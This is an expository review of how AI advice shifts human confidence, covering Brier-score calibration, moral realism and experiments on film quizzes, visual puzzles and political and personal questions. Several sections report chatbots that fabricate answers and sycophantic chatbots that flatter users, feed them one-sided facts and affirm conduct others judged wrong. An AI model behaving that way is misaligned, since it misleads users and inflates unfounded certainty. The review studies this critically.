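# Calibration of human confidence after AI advice in domains with no ground truth

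## What calibration means, and what is lost without a correct answer

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance to each of many claims, about 70% of those claims are true. Meteorologists worked out much of the mathematics to check rain forecasts, and psychologists applied it to human judgement in general. Both groups could check each judgement against ground truth, an agreed correct answer such as whether it rained.

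People also form confident judgements on contested questions, for which no agreed answer is available. They disagree about abortion, taxes, immigration and whether a friend behaved badly, and many now discuss these questions with AI chatbots. In tasks that do have correct answers, people's confidence tends to move toward the confidence an AI displays, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Such a shift is much harder to assess on a contested question.

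A voter might be 70% sure that a cap on rents in her city does more good than harm, and 85% sure after discussing it with a chatbot. Statisticians call the 70% her prior and the 85% her posterior. It is hard to tell whether her confidence is now better founded or only higher.

### Marking confidence when the answer is known

Confidence here means the probability that a person gives to a claim. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, start from the subjectivist view that this probability is a degree of belief, a purely internal state, and that there is no "correct" probability in the world to compare it with. But we can often find out whether the claim is true. A single case tells us little, because someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 allows a 30% chance that it is false. If she gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 of them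 are true, however, something is wrong with her assessments.

The usual way to put a number on this is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed at the US Weather Bureau. For each claim, take the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then square the gaps and average them over all N claims:

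Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − x)²

Lower is better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 belongs to someone who is always certain and always wrong. (Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every figure.)

Suppose someone makes ten judgements at 80% confidence and gets six right. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each right judgement and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each wrong one, so her score, the average, is 0.28. If she had made the same ten judgements at 60%, the squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.36, and her score would be 0.24, which is better because lower scores mean less error. She knows no more in the second case, and her score improves only because her stated confidence now equals the share she gets right.

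A forecaster cannot improve her expected Brier score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes a claim is true with probability p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Brier had this in mind when he warned that a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, deceives only himself.

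A person can be well calibrated and still know almost nothing. Suppose 60 out of 100 claims are true. One person is 60% confident in every claim. Another is 90% confident in 50 of them, of which 45 are true, and 30% confident in the other 50, of which 15 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second person can tell which claims are more likely to be true. Forecasters call this ability resolution.

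The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, and a standard decomposition separates them. It groups the judgements by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, or base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions. The score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty.

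| Judgements | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time, 60% true | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% every time, 60% true | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30%, true at those rates | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Brier's data show the same contrast. In one set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The best constant forecast, 30%, would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, and the actual forecasts scored about 0.10. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. These forecasters were far too sure of rain, but they could tell wet periods from dry ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair calibration, but relabelling the numbers cannot add resolution that the forecasts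 lack.

*Calibeating* (2022) shows that a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as she likes, and argues that tests of expertise should therefore use the whole Brier score. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) adds that randomized strategies can achieve calibration over a sequence of forecasts without any knowledge of the process behind the events. So even where correct answers exist, an improvement in people's calibration after AI advice would not show whether they had learned anything about the subject, since they might just have become more cautious in general.

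Overconfidence, the familiar failure of calibration, is confidence that exceeds the share of right answers, as it did by twenty points in the ten judgements at 80%. Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings of the word in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right figure less than half the time. On a single two-option question, overestimation and overprecision are the same, because someone too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is also too sure of having answered correctly. The worry about the voter is overconfidence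 in both of these senses.

One answer would also settle little in her case. If the rent cap turned out to do more good than harm, her score on this claim would be 0.0225 at 85%, against 0.09 had she stayed at 70%. If it turned out to do more harm, her score would be 0.7225 instead of 0.49. The possible loss is more than three times the possible gain, so moving from 70% to 85% improves her score on average only if claims like this one are true more than 77.5% of the time. A researcher would need many such claims to find out whether they are. Twenty would be too few, because someone whose claims are true 70% of the time still gets 17 or more out of 20 right about one time in nine.

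### Why the answer may be missing

The claim that the cap does more good than harm combines several questions, which lack answers for different reasons. Depending on the reason, calibration keeps its full meaning in some cases and may lose it altogether in others.

Some questions can't be answered now but can be later, such as whether the city's average rent will be lower in three years than it is today. Calibration applies to these questions without any change. A researcher can record the voter's probability before and after the chat, wait three years and score both, provided the question was worded precisely enough at the start that no one can dispute the outcome. The drawbacks are the delay and the narrower subject, since questions with clear outcomes seldom cover everything people disagree about.

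Other answers are missing because experts disagree, for example about whether the cap has led developers to build fewer new homes than they otherwise would have. There is presumably a fact of the matter, but nobody can observe the city without the cap, and competent economists may read the indirect evidence differently. Calibration still has a meaning here, because some definite share of the voter's claims of this sort is true, even though nobody can measure it. Expert opinion is evidence about the answer, so a voter who is 95% sure of something that half the specialists reject should be able to explain what those specialists have missed. But expert opinion is a poor substitute for the correct answer, since the specialists may share a mistake.

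When the answers are never learned, even an ideally consistent reasoner cannot always expect to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems on when a coherent person, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, should expect to be calibrated. She should always expect it if she learns each outcome before making her next judgement. Without such feedback, on a set of events she regards as interchangeable, she should expect it only if she also regards them as independent. Political beliefs are rarely independent. Suppose the voter's views on ten housing policies all rest on one theory of how landlords behave, which she thinks is 70% likely to be true, and that the theory is either right about all ten or wrong about all ten. She should then give each view a probability of 70%, even though she knows in advance that either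 100% or 0% of them will be right. A bad result on a set of linked questions is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same result on as many independent questions.

A third obstacle is that the answer depends on values. Even if everyone agreed on the facts about rents and building, someone would still have to weigh the security of present tenants against the interests of people who have yet to find a home. Philosophers disagree about what a probability could mean here. Moral realists hold that moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks of them. On their view, 85% confidence that the cap is unjust is like 85% confidence in an unproved mathematical claim, and calibration is well defined even though there is no accepted procedure for finding the answers. Some realists also identify moral facts with ordinary facts, such as those about human welfare, which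 would in principle allow evidence to settle at least part of the question.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind, but they differ on what follows for confidence. For an expressivist, who takes a moral judgement to express an attitude more than to describe anything, 85% may indicate how settled the attitude is, with no obvious connection to a share of right answers. (Many expressivists still try to make sense of ordinary talk of moral truth and doubt, and would want to keep some notion of being too sure.) A relativist or constructivist ties moral truth to a standpoint, such as the verdict the voter would reach with full information and careful reflection. Calibration then has a target in the voter's own considered values, and a researcher could partly test it by asking her to predict what she will think after hearing the best case on each side. An error theorist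 holds that all claims that something is morally right or wrong are false. If that is correct, the calibrated confidence in any such claim is zero, and practically everyone is overconfident.

Researchers can study the voter without settling this dispute. They can often separate the factual part of her claim from how she weighs the outcomes by asking how likely she thinks it is that the cap slows building, and then how she would judge the cap if it did. If the chatbot changed only her estimate of the effect on building, this is an ordinary question of calibration. If it changed how much she cares about people who have yet to find a home, her 85% reflects a change of values, and realists and anti-realists disagree about whether she can be right or wrong about that.

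Finally, there may be no fact for reasons unrelated to morals. "Harm" is vague, and so is "more good than harm" when the effects differ in kind and no common scale exists. If the cap leaves one group slightly safer and another slightly poorer, the meaning of the words may not determine whether the claim is true, and then there is no 1 or 0 to put into the Brier score. Some philosophers of vagueness reply that there is always a sharp boundary which we cannot locate, so for them this is another hidden fact. Everyone else can switch to a question that can have an answer, such as whether most residents will say in a survey that the cap has helped them. The voter's calibration on that question is well defined, but it is calibration about what residents will say.

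### Feeling certain of an opinion

Many studies of opinion measure attitude certainty instead of asking for probabilities. Attitude certainty is how sure people feel about being for or against something, often rated on a scale from "not certain at all" to "very certain". A rating of 8 out of 9 can't be read as 89%, because nobody can say what share of opinions rated 8 ought to be correct. No tally of right and wrong answers could therefore show that an 8 was too high. Certainty ratings also don't constrain one another as probabilities do. A voter who gives 70% to the claim that the cap does more good than harm must give 30% to its denial.

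The feeling has at least two parts. *Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (2007) distinguishes attitude clarity, the sense that one knows what one's attitude is, from attitude correctness, the sense that the attitude is valid. A factor analysis supported the distinction. In experiments, expressing an attitude repeatedly affected clarity, while learning that other people agree affected correctness. Both clarity and correctness made attitudes harder to change by counter-argument. The voter might be entirely clear that she favours the rent cap and still, without contradiction, allow a 30% chance that it does more harm than good, because the 30% is about the cap's effect on the city rather than her own attitude.

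Clarity can also rise without any new information about the issue. In an experiment in *Values and attitude certainty* (2022), 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. Some then received a fake computer analysis saying that their thoughts rested strongly on their important values, others received one saying that they rested only weakly on them, and a control group got no feedback. Clarity averaged 6.36 on a nine-point scale after the "strong" feedback, 5.57 after the "weak" feedback and 5.59 in the control group, although attitudes toward the policies did not differ. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on correctness, but average correctness was also highest after the "strong" feedback, at 5.57, compared with 5.18 after the "weak" feedback and 4.92 in the control group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that value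 feedback raises clarity than that it has no effect on correctness.

A conversation with a chatbot can supply several of these ingredients at once. A user states her view, restates it in answer to questions, and hears that it reflects a concern for fairness and perhaps that it is reasonable. Any of this might make her feel more certain, though none of it is evidence about what the cap does to the city. Researchers studying calibration therefore have to ask for the probability of a definite claim and can't use a rise on a certainty scale instead. The certainty rating may still be worth collecting, since certainty affects how open people are to changing their minds.

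### Three ways for confidence to be better

Even when judgements are stated as probabilities, deciding which is better requires a standard. Research on judgement has long used two, correspondence and coherence, which Dunwoody (2009) describes in *Introduction to the special issue*, following the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Correspondence is accuracy about empirical events, and calibration and the Brier score are measures of it. Coherence is conformity to logic or some other formal model, such as the rules of probability.

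An advantage of coherence is that researchers can check it without knowing the correct answer. Suppose the voter, now 85% sure that the cap does more good than harm, is also 90% sure that it will slow building, and 80% sure that if it does, the harm will outweigh the good. The last two figures imply at least a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) that the cap does more harm than good, so she should be at most 28% sure that it does more good than harm. A researcher can see this inconsistency without knowing anything about housing. However, the check doesn't show which number is wrong, and a person can pass it with beliefs that are consistent but absurd.

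Some evidence suggests that coherent people also tend to be accurate. *How generalizable is good judgment?* compared superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience. The superforecasters did as well as the others or better on tests of coherence. But this is a difference between people, so it gives little reason to think that one person's belief has become more accurate because it stayed coherent while a chatbot persuaded her to raise her confidence from 70% to 85%.

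Confidence can still be judged by its responsiveness to reasons, meaning whether it changed because of considerations that bear on the claim, and by about as much as they warrant. For evidence about facts, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. It multiplies a person's prior odds by how many times likelier she was to hear what she heard if the claim is true than if it is false. The voter moved from 70% (odds of 7 to 3) to 85% (odds of 17 to 3), which is justified only if what the chatbot told her was about 2.4 times (17 divided by 7) as likely if the cap does more good than harm as if it does not. If the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its users whatever they think, she would have heard much the same in either case. The multiplier is then close to 1, and she should have stayed near 70%.

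This standard covers more than the arithmetic. A reason can be a consideration the voter had overlooked, such as the position of people who want to move to the city, and expressivists can criticise her for ignoring it just as realists can. But this standard is harder to apply than the other two, because someone has to judge which reasons are good and how much weight each deserves, and people disagree about that too on contested questions.

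Confidence can also meet some of these standards and fail others. If a cap does more good than harm, a flattering chatbot may raise the voter's confidence that it does to 85%. Her confidence is then closer to the truth, and it may be perfectly coherent. But it is no better founded, because the same chatbot would have pushed her just as far in favour of a harmful cap.

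## What AI advice does to confidence when answers can be checked

When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell whether AI advice makes people's confidence better founded or only higher. They collect answers and confidence ratings from people with and without the advice, then check the answers. Most of this work uses quiz questions, puzzles and images, which are very different from policy questions without a known answer, such as whether to cap rents. But it shows how people respond to a fluent answer and decide whether to trust its source, and I see no obvious reason for them to be more careful when nobody can correct them.

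### More confident and less accurate

Confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model would tend to make up its answers.

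In the first experiment the model replied live. The later experiments reused its replies, three for each question, and showed each participant one of the three at random. Of these 18 replies, 16 were wrong, one was right (a green turtle) and one was half right (it correctly described a football kit as white, but gave the trim as blue instead of red). The replies often contradicted one another, which participants couldn't notice because they saw only one version. For example, the animal on the bow of a pirate ship was a boar in one reply, a crocodile in another and a wolf in the third.

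In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Half of them earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence | Confidence minus share right |
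|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 30 | 2 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 76 | 66 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 38 | 4 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 74 | 56 |

If the ratings are read as percentages, people's average confidence roughly matched their accuracy without AI and exceeded it by 66 points with AI. However, the question didn't define the scale as a probability, and an average can hide errors that cancel out. Pooled over the last three experiments, with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

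Someone who copied a reply to every question would have got between 6% and 11% right, depending on whether the white kit counted, which is about how accurate people with AI were. People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%, but their confidence hardly changed. In the last experiment, the replies appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in a search engine, and still misled people. Without money at stake, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1% and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%.

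The researchers chose questions on which this model fails, so the 66-point gap doesn't estimate how overconfident AI usually makes people. They also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the question about a character's car but often got the others right. A participant whose chatbots have been right about three times in four could reasonably be 76% confident in a reply, and would look badly overconfident here only because the questions were chosen for the model's failures. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. The experiments do establish that participants mostly couldn't tell from reading a false reply that it was false, and that having an answer in front of them was enough to make them confident.

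A similar rise occurs in a task closer to everyday use. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive AI advice or not, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. These tasks have no single correct plan, but the researchers had deleted one key step from each AI plan, which gave them something to check. People who chose to take or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the AI's plan thoroughly and missed key information.

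### What an explanation adds

Chatbots usually give reasons along with their answers, and the two can have different effects. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. They could revise their answer at each stage, and each time they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

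| Stage | Right | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. Seeing the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, and its effect didn't differ significantly between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The sample was small, and confidence rose by only a fifth of a point. The study can't show whether participants ended up too confident, because a rating of 3.81 out of 5 can't be compared directly with a share of right answers.

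Explanations can also make people more accurate. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its written explanation got 72.5% right, which was more than the AI. They corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. The researchers report no confidence ratings for this task, so it isn't clear whether people's confidence rose as much as their accuracy.

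The difference may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question more easily than they can compare a written account of a visual pattern with the picture. Arguments about politics and morals are also verbal, but they often rest on facts and value judgements that readers can't check in the same way. Reading an explanation of why rent caps slow building might help someone notice that the argument is weak, or it might only make them more confident in the conclusion.

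The wording of an answer also affects people's confidence in it. People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers calls the mismatch between models' knowledge and people's perception of it the calibration gap (UC Irvine, 2025). Answers that express uncertainty can narrow this gap. In an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty made participants less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. Their accuracy rose, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

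### Knowing how good one's own judgement is

Advice helps most when people know how much they need it. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 732 people, who looked at 160 photographs and gave the probability that the person in each was over 21. The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's probability for half of the photographs. They told these participants, correctly, that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best. Nobody learned the correct ages during the task.

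Caplin and colleagues first measured how well calibrated each person was when judging, without AI, whether people in photographs were over 21. Their measure was the gap between a person's average confidence and the share of that person's judgements that were right. A stated probability of 20% that someone was over 21 counted as 80% confidence that she was younger. The measure is rough, because overconfidence on some photographs can cancel underconfidence on others, but the main results held under a different measure. Among people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average.

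The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more, a fifth of the average effect. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people benefited less mainly because they ignored the AI when it was right, and underconfident people mainly because they followed it when it was wrong.

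In this experiment, people generally used the AI too little. It was more accurate than 94% of those working alone, yet 68% of the participants who had its help did worse than if they had copied it. Film-quiz participants, by contrast, followed an AI that was nearly always wrong. Part of the explanation may be that everyone forms their own impression of a photograph and can defend it, while few people remember film details such as a pirate ship's figurehead.

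Caplin and colleagues also simulated what would happen if everyone knew their own ability exactly. The AI reduced the gap between stronger and weaker participants (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of accuracy) from 5.8 to 3.9 points, and perfect calibration reduced it to 2.3 in the simulation. The 2.3 figure comes from a statistical model, not from an experiment that improved people's calibration. It still suggests that knowing one's own ability is useful, but this knowledge is hard to get on contested questions. A voter with a view on rent caps has never received a score for her past judgements of housing policy, so she has little idea how much weight her own opinion deserves against a chatbot's.

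### Taking on the AI's confidence

People tend to become about as sure as those they work with, a tendency called confidence alignment, and they also drift toward the confidence an AI displays. According to Cau and Spano's review of a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, this shift persisted after the AI was gone. It worsened calibration for the majority, who had been overconfident to begin with.

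Aligning with an AI's confidence can also improve people's measured calibration without improving their judgment. In Cau and Spano's second study, 159 people predicted incomes, first without AI and then under one of three conditions. One group gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and could then revise. This group's confidence matched its accuracy better than that of a group with no AI. (The researchers used the expected calibration error, which resembles the miscalibration part of the Brier score but doesn't square the gaps between confidence and accuracy.) Cau and Spano attribute the improvement to people agreeing too much with the AI's answers and confidence, rather than assessing the advice critically. Someone who copies both from a well-calibrated AI will be well calibrated while she has it, even if she doesn't evaluate its advice.

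An AI that is right 94% of the time should express high confidence, but a novice who adopts the same confidence and is right only 70% of the time when judging alone will be overconfident by 24 points. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested whether novices would learn better calibration from an AI that displayed less confidence. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first made 100 judgements, each followed by the correct answer, then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally made judgements with neither feedback nor AI.

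All participants saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious and understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were often close to certain. A third saw only the predicted category. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, close to the 0.036 of the probabilities it was shown, while the other two groups stayed near their starting values of 0.062 and 0.067.

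People in the cautious group seem to have learned to be less certain more than they learned about cells. At the start, nearly half of all judgements were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. In the cautious group, that share fell below 40%. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, and the cautious group's resolution did not improve reliably more than the other groups'. Greater caution was an improvement here because the answer key showed that these people had been too sure.

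A chatbot that sounded modest about politics might lower its users' confidence in much the same way. But without an answer key, nobody could tell whether it had corrected their overconfidence or made them doubt beliefs that deserved more confidence. The experiment also shows that an AI's calibration does not reliably predict how the AI affects people, since people learned nothing about calibration from the display that best described the AI's accuracy.

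### Judging an adviser when no feedback comes

How much confidence advice should add depends on how reliable the adviser is. With feedback, people can roughly track how often an adviser is right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that without feedback people rely on whether the adviser agrees with their own judgements, especially the confident ones. If you are certain of an answer and an adviser disagrees, you conclude that the adviser is probably wrong and trust them less next time, but you learn little from the disagreement if you were only guessing.

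This is a sensible method under certain conditions. Suppose a person is right with probability a on a question with two options, and an adviser is right with probability b. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is 80% accurate on 62% of questions, and with one who is 60% accurate on 54%, a difference of 8 points. On questions where the person is confident, and right 95% of the time, the figures are 77% and 59%, a difference of 18 points. Confident judgements are therefore a better test of an adviser. If the person does no better than chance, every adviser agrees half the time, and agreement can't be used to tell good advisers from bad ones.

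Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which contained more. Participants gave an answer with a confidence rating, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. In each pair, one adviser was reliably right when she sounded sure, while the other's apparent confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

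In this first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors, and participants did well without feedback. They changed their confidence more in response to advisers who were more accurate or whose tone was informative, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. Participants' ratings of trust showed the same pattern, though in the group without feedback these differences were just short of significance. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of feedback.

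Errors are often not independent, because people follow the same news and share the same biases. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung therefore varied how often each adviser agreed with the participant separately from how often she was right. They did this by controlling how often she agreed when the participant was right and when he was wrong. Their settings imply how confident a participant who is right 70% of the time should be after hearing each adviser:

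| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with participant | Chance participant is right if adviser agrees | Chance participant is right if adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row tends to share the participant's mistakes. She agrees slightly more often when he is wrong than when he is right, so her agreement should lower his confidence from 70% to 69%. The adviser in the second row disagrees twice as often, mostly when he is wrong, so her agreement should raise his confidence to 92%.

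Participants who received no feedback rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more trustworthy, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. More accurate advisers did have more influence on participants' revised answers, but agreement had a larger effect. Feedback made the ratings sensitive to accuracy, but participants still placed some extra trust in agreeable advisers, even though the feedback had shown that these advisers were no more accurate than the others.

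A chatbot that tends to agree with its users will look reliable by this standard, whether or not its answers are accurate. The method also assumes that people are more often right when they are confident, which is in doubt on contested questions. The assumption holds for the dot task because confidence there comes partly from how clearly someone saw the boxes. But a voter's strongest political convictions may come from her upbringing or her friends. If those convictions are mistaken, she will trust advisers who share them and distrust those who could correct her.

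### An assistant that is always wrong

Conversation might offer other clues, such as weak arguments or contradictions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined whether people notice them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

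The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second were not. In both experiments, the final question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. Its final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Some groups in this experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows the share of students in conversations who adopted the model's answer to the final question.

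| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

People became much warier of the assistant that had misled them, but only when they got feedback. The 10-point gap in the last row, for people without feedback, is not statistically significant. People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, rather than coming to trust it slowly as a good record accumulated. Their reliance changed mainly when they saw evidence that it had been wrong.

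In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 0 means a coin toss, as the researchers' baseline assumes, the probability people gave to their answer rose from about 60% to 88%. But their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Accuracy had little room to improve because the assistant argued for the correct answer only about half the time.

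In the first four conversations, which concerned questions they felt sure about, people without feedback were better at resisting false claims than true ones. When the assistant disagreed with them in the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. True answers had no such advantage among people who saw only a hint, which suggests that hearing the arguments helped participants recognise a bad case. These comparisons were exploratory, and the advantage was present from the first conversation in the second experiment but not in the third. People who had repeatedly rejected an assistant's claims still went on to trust it as much as before, judging each claim without counting its weakness against the assistant.

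In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, by contrast, people did learn whom to trust without feedback, probably from how often each adviser agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that cue. Their participants had answered the first four questions confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, and the assistant agreed with them on exactly two in every group, so participants couldn't judge its quality from agreement. These participants also had only four conversations to learn from, whereas Pescetelli and Yeung's heard each adviser about a hundred times. A language model can also explain away an implausible answer, which an adviser who only says "left" or "right" can't do.

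In a fourth experiment, with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that a language model persuaded people more often than human advisers did, 83% of the time against 65%. The model already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record.

Feedback limited people's trust in a bad assistant, but many of the questions people ask never produce any. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical, interpersonal and political questions are never decisively resolved. A voter who asks about rent caps can notice a poor argument, but she will not find out whether the last five persuasive ones were wrong. If she judges the chatbot by how often it agrees with her firm beliefs, her trust in it may grow with every conversation.

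Without an answer key, researchers also could not have told from the film experiments whether the AI was right. They would have seen only that people with AI answered more questions and felt more confident, which would also have happened if the AI had been right.

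## What AI advice does to certainty on contested questions

Researchers can't count right answers on contested questions, so they measure outcomes such as how extreme or certain an opinion becomes, or whether people who lean in opposite directions end up further apart. Their findings seem to conflict. Experiments on politics and on personal conflicts found that agreeable chatbots made people surer of what they already thought. But across a wide range of decisions, an AI that clearly favoured its users' views still drew people who disagreed with each other closer together. Differences in what the researchers told the chatbots to do, and in what they compared them with, explain much of this discrepancy.

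### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of their view, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One group used the chatbot with no special instructions. The researchers told the chatbot to validate people's views in a second group, and to question those views and offer other perspectives in a third. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats, which shows how much the ratings change when people just chat with an AI and answer the same questions twice.

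The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, dropped the ordinary chatbot. It split the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts about the topic and versions that only agreed or disagreed.

Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. The researchers had expected the ordinary GPT-4o to make people more extreme too, but it had no significant effect on extremity.

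In the third experiment, people ended up more extreme after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, and that validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

This makes the added certainty harder to criticise than if praise had produced it. A voter who hears four accurate points in favour of rent caps has learned something about them and may reasonably become surer. But she would be wrong to treat those points as a fair sample of all the relevant ones. Participants seem to have been unlikely to notice that the points were selected, since they saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants made a similar mistake when they trusted advisers for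 agreeing with them.

The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Moore and Healy's term for overrating oneself relative to others is overplacement. A few minutes of agreement give people almost no evidence of how intelligent they are compared with others, whereas even one-sided facts about immigration are some evidence about immigration.

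### Personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also affirmed the user in 51% of online forum posts where members had voted that the user was in the wrong, although a majority vote is a debatable moral standard.

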